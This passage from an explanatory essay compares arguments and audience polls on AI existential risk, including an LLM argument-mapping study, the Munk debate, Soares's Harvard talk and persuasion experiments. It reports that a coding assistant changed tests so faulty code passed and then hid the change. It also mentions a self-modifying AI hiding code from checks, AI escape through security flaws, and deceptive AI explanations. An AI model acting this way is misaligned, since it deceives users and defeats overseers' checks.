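Koçak and colleagues illustrate their method with interviews of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. The models recorded LeCun as concluding that dangers such as rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI persuasion are overstated and manageable.

LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He thinks developers can build a system as clever as a cat, add guardrails, and work up from there. In his view, people have little reason to give AI a desire to dominate, and if some systems do go rogue, people can use good ones against them. He compares AI with jet engines, which engineers made safer by improving the design over decades. He also thinks language models give little real help to someone making a bioweapon.

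The part of his argument about persuasion looks like this in the study's notation:

(P45 + P46) + (P47 + P48) ⇒ C4

P45 is the forecast that a persuasive AI will face each person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever. P46 is that the assistant will block the attack. P47 is that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and P48 is that AI breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. These premises lead to the conclusion, C4.

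The models recorded this as one of three parallel routes to C4, which, taken literally, might suggest that any one route is enough. But an assistant that blocks persuasion would not stop a bioweapon, so LeCun probably needs all three routes to cover all three dangers.

Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence permanently is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine. He expects AI systems to keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and encounter people with bad intentions. He compares guaranteeing their safety to writing the most complex software ever without a bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever done this. Yampolskiy also argues that mathematical verification never provides certainty, that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code where nobody was checking, and that an existential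 catastrophe leaves no second chance.

The models found seven clashes between the two arguments and classed three as roots:

- **Forecast:** will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Causal:** could good AI systems contain rogue ones, so that people recover from a failure?
- **Factual:** does the history of successful countermeasures apply to a danger that allows no second chance?

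They treated the other four as consequences of the first. One of the four was whether jet engines or perpetual motion machines are the better comparison.

None of the three questions depends on LeCun's employer or Yampolskiy's reputation, so the map does separate the arguments from the speakers. However, the premises behind the first question don't really conflict under the study's own rules, because one person could believe both. AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself.

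The other two roots both set a claim by LeCun against Yampolskiy's premise about second chances. That premise is true by definition for extinction, and LeCun doesn't need to deny it. His argument requires that smaller failures will come first and give people time to correct the problem. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about this when they discussed warning shots.

Even the two conclusions may be compatible. Airlines manage the risk of crashes although nobody can guarantee that a plane will never crash. Someone could likewise agree with LeCun that the risks are manageable and with Yampolskiy that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. The remaining disagreement would be about how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values. Koçak and colleagues write that the two speakers don't disagree over values, since both treat extinction as unacceptable. But neither chain, as the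 models recorded it, contains an evaluative premise.

The labels are also uncertain when people disagree about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for existential risk were untestable speculation, while Yudkowsky described how a misaligned AI might escape through security flaws. The models classed the two men's disagreement about testability as factual, but when Koçak and colleagues settled some unclear labels by hand, they classed disputes about valid grounds for belief as evaluative. They acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. This gap is important because participants in the 2023 project also disagreed about evidence.

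### Common arguments on each side

Koçak and colleagues also had the models group each side's arguments by the causes they relied on. The most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, which 12 guests made, was that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Ten guests argued that technology in general was advancing beyond human control, and ten argued that a self-improving AI would escape human control.

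On the optimistic side, ten guests saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Eight thought the real danger was people misusing AI, and five argued that AI would have no motive to harm anyone because it had not evolved drives such as a desire for dominance.

These counts show which arguments the guests used, not which ones are sound or convinced listeners. The date of an interview also matters, because progress in 2026 has badly weakened the case that superintelligence is nowhere in sight, but has much less bearing on whether AI would have a motive to cause harm. The interviews also cover eight years, so the models could pair a remark about the state of AI in 2018 with one from 2026, even though the speakers might have agreed if they had talked in the same year.

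### How far to trust the extraction

Two doctoral students checked the models' work on thirty randomly chosen summaries by first extracting the arguments themselves and then reviewing the models' output. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains, and they had found arguments that the models missed. Koçak and colleagues then improved the system. In June 2026, the students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing that the models had invented.

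This is good evidence that the models can break a summary into premises. But the students worked from summaries that the models had written, not from the interviews. If a summary had left out a qualification or misrepresented a joke, the students would not have known. They also checked the same thirty summaries both times, so the second test doesn't show how well the improved system handles material that nobody had reviewed.

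The students did not check the later steps, which produced the findings about causes and forecasts. For those steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed. For 86% of the pairs of conclusions on existential risk, all three models agreed on whether the two conflicted. DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the clashes on the final list and located 60% of them in exactly the same premises. Models can agree and be wrong, especially if they learned from similar text. The LeCun and Yampolskiy example suggests that people should check a sample of the clashes as well.

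The models' makers have a stake in the debate. OpenAI made GPT-4.1, which made the final decision at every stage, and Anthropic made Claude. The guests included OpenAI's Sam Altman. There is no sign that the models favoured their makers, and using models from three companies provides some protection against such bias. Koçak and colleagues published their instructions to the models and the results for each pair, so critics could repeat the analysis with other models to see whether the answers change.

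Unstated premises need particular care because a model that treats a speaker as coherent will supply whatever premises the argument needs, and may make the argument better than the one the speaker had in mind. This helps a reader who wants to test the strongest form of the argument, but it is less useful as a record of why two people disagree, because the speaker might reject an added premise. In an adversarial collaboration, the other side could ask the speaker whether they accept it.

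Fridman chose the guests, so they don't represent experts or the public. Koçak and colleagues deliberately didn't judge whether any premise was true or any argument sound. A reader can learn from their map that LeCun's argument relies on progress being gradual, but has to look elsewhere for evidence about how gradual it will be.

### Whether maps improve reasoning

The best evidence that mapping helps people reason comes from teaching. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Cullen, Fan and colleagues studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar at Princeton in which students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The researchers tested the students and a control group on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than the control group. If improvements follow a bell curve,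 the average seminar student improved more than about 76% of the control group. Markers who did not know which group had written each essay also scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher.

These effects are large, but the researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, so its students may have been unusually keen. The students also received individual feedback every week, which might have helped even without the maps. And they learned by making maps, whereas most people who use a map of AI risk will only read it.

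*Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study* describes a smaller experiment, in which Cullen and Sharma gave people recruited online an argument for a wall along the southern border of the United States, either as prose or as a map with the same content. Among those who read the prose, opponents of the wall thought the argument less intelligent than supporters did, but this difference disappeared among those who read the map.

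To check whether the diagram merely looked clever, Cullen and Sharma rearranged its claims so that the links no longer made sense. Opponents then rated the argument 3.6 on average and supporters 4.8, much as they had with the prose. The original diagram's logical structure, rather than its appearance, therefore seems to have made opponents judge the argument more favourably.

The map changed opinions much less than it changed those ratings. Opponents' support for the wall rose by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale after the map and by 0.06 after the prose, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. This pilot study measured several outcomes, so some results may not hold up in a larger one.

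A map also can't remove the reader's own bias. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports an experiment where people rated good and bad arguments on eight political topics. They could tell the difference, but agreeing with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. Someone whose job depends on AI risk being high or low might judge an anonymous premise just as unfairly as one with a rival's name on it.

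Neither Koçak and colleagues nor Cullen and his coauthors measured whether a map changes anyone's forecast of AI risk. Researchers could test this by giving people Carlsmith's argument as prose, as a map or as a jumbled map, with his name and employer on half the copies, and asking them to put a probability on the risk before and after reading. If the name affected the forecasts of people who read the prose but not of those who read the map, that would be direct evidence that mapping helps people judge an argument apart from its author.

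## Audience opinion before and after public debates

The audience at a public debate judges the speakers' voices and manners along with their premises, whereas an argument map can leave the speakers out. The audience also has an hour or two, while participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had months. Organisers often poll the audience at the start and the end and report the change, as they did at two events on AI risk, in Toronto in 2023 and at Harvard in 2026.

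### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT in favour, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against. Credentials could not settle the question, because Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. Both sides also had interests at stake. LeCun worked for Meta. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* notes that Tegmark was president of the institute that had published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

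According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), 67% of voters supported the motion at the start and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The final vote was 64% to 36%. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won by gaining three percentage points.

The final count is doubtful. Karl von Wendt (2023) reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently failed at the end and the organisers then asked for votes by email. He did not know how many people replied. The video of the debate showed a different result, 61% to 39%. Munk Debates' results page doesn't mention a fault, so the evidence for one is mainly von Wendt's account. If he is right and 400 people replied, chance alone could have moved the result by almost five points either way, even if they were a random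 sample of the audience.

Even a perfect count would have revealed little. Suppose both sides argued equally well and a random tenth of each side's voters switched. The motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, falling from 67% to about 64%, because the more popular side has more voters to lose. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but in this example 10% of the audience switch and the net change is still only about 3 points.

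The motion also gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way. According to von Wendt, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible but people would keep it under control, while Mitchell did not expect it in the foreseeable future. A vote against the motion doesn't show which of these incompatible views the voter accepted.

An earlier debate, on whether to distrust the promises of AI, produced a much larger swing. VICE's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* reported that support for the motion rose from 30% to 59%. That audience could also vote "undecided", and the share who did fell from 29% to 11%. The Munk figures don't include an undecided category, so they may not reflect people who went from unsure to convinced.

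### Nate Soares at Harvard

Soares, the most pessimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the talk with the claim that the race to create superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction".

Soares argued that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and that training produces drives that only roughly match what people want. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives one of his examples. A coding assistant told to fix a program sometimes changes the tests instead, so that the faulty program passes. When the user objects, it apologises, but sometimes it changes the tests again and hides the change better.

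The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Soares then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier AI did. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. LeCun had been on stage in Toronto to defend the opposite view, but nobody had that role at this event.

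In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the results of identical anonymous surveys taken before and after the event. They asked attendees how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

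| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move between the midpoints of these ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

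The Harvard respondents were unusually worried before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend an event with a provocative title, that many didn't complete the surveys, and that some may have felt social pressure to give a higher number after the talk. They also call the evidence about experts weak. They don't mention that the study had no comparison group, or that they were measuring the effect of their own event, where Soares was promoting his book.

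The event probably did cause most of the rise, since little else happened in that hour. A comparison group would have helped show which aspects of the event mattered. If the organisers had sent a random half of the audience to hear LeCun instead, that half might have moved just as far in the other direction.

### Why newcomers may move more

Experts have usually heard the arguments made in a debate before. Suppose one argument has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe. A newcomer who gave catastrophe a 50% chance should raise that to 75% after hearing it, while an expert who took it into account years ago should not change their estimate. If the newcomer later hears an equally strong argument on the other side, they should return to 50%.

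In the Harvard data, the groups gave similar estimates before the talk, however much they had heard about the subject. Afterwards, the less familiar groups gave higher estimates than the more familiar ones. If hearing the case for danger raised people's estimates permanently, those who had heard a great deal should have started higher. Perhaps they had since met good counterarguments, or perhaps the effect of a talk fades. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again weeks later, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

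Experts may also be stubborn, or have reputations that depend on their existing views. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside AI risk, with people moving less towards an AI's position when their initial beliefs were stronger. The 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, most of whom knew the subject well, also changed their views little in eight weeks. One would expect little change both from people who have already weighed the evidence and from people who refuse to.

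The difference between experts and others at Harvard is uncertain. If experts were just as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten experts would do so. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone whose mind had just changed may have been more willing to say they had known little.

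### Persuasion and soundness

Kestin and Soares calculate a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in the audience's estimates. The ratio compares the hypothesis that people who changed their answers were much more likely to raise them than lower them with the hypothesis that both were equally likely. It has no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

The rise is also only weak evidence that Soares's argument is sound. He has worked on the subject for over a decade and would probably have persuaded some newcomers even if his argument were subtly flawed.

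Experiments with AI have separated persuasion from soundness more directly. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for ten minutes, on randomly assigned sides of questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, the odds that the person would agree with it more afterward were 81% higher than with a human opponent. Without those details, it had no statistically reliable advantage. Such details may help a debater choose which reasons to mention, but they have no bearing on whether the debater's position is right.

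Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people believed false headlines more when an AI classified them as true, and adding an explanation increased this effect by almost half.

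A good argument can also fail to change a listener's mind. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points in the Toronto debate, but moved towards Bengio's position. The commenter already knew and agreed with most of what LeCun and Mitchell said, so only Bengio told them anything new.

### The same argument under another name

Everyone in Toronto heard the same four speakers, and everyone at Harvard heard Soares, so neither poll can be used to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speakers. Several research teams have separated the two by giving people the same text, or a chat with the same AI, and varying who they thought the source was.

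Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. Most participants believed the label they saw.

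*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) studied 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or something else that experts reject. All of them chatted with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief, but some were told they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between those told this and the rest. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected they were talking to an AI, but excluding them did not change the result. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind* describes a similar experiment in which ChatGPT reduced people's certainty in false or unsupported beliefs even when they thought they were talking to a layperson.

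Labels saying who wrote a comment affected people's ratings of its logic more when the reasoning was bad. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Sound comments got similar ratings regardless of the label. Fallacious ones averaged 3.35 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI and 2.40 when there was no label. People seem to have been more forgiving when the label named a human, and they also spent less time on the task. Three language models that rated the same comments were largely unaffected by the labels.

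Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, which may be why their labels made so little difference. But the effect of bad arguments doesn't always depend on their source either. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article influenced the reasoning of 1,223 people whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. The source also sometimes seems to matter for good arguments. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews a study of 554 people by Ballot and colleagues, in which talking to a language model reduced belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought the model was human.

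None of these labels told people that the speaker had something to gain, which is the usual accusation in disputes about AI risk. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning closer to that accusation in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they told an AI to argue against each person's view on a political question, or to take a random side if the person was near the middle. Some people first read a warning that AI can have motives other than accuracy and may present evidence selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by about half (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

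This suggests that people discount an argument when they suspect its source of a motive. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people discounted bad arguments more than good ones. If they didn't, the same warning before a talk on AI risk would protect an audience from a misleading speaker but also make an honest one less persuasive.

Warnings about the source don't always work, either. In the experiments with the misleading article, a warning about AI lowered people's trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Rebutting the misinformation reduced that influence, but only the warning and rebuttal together eliminated it.
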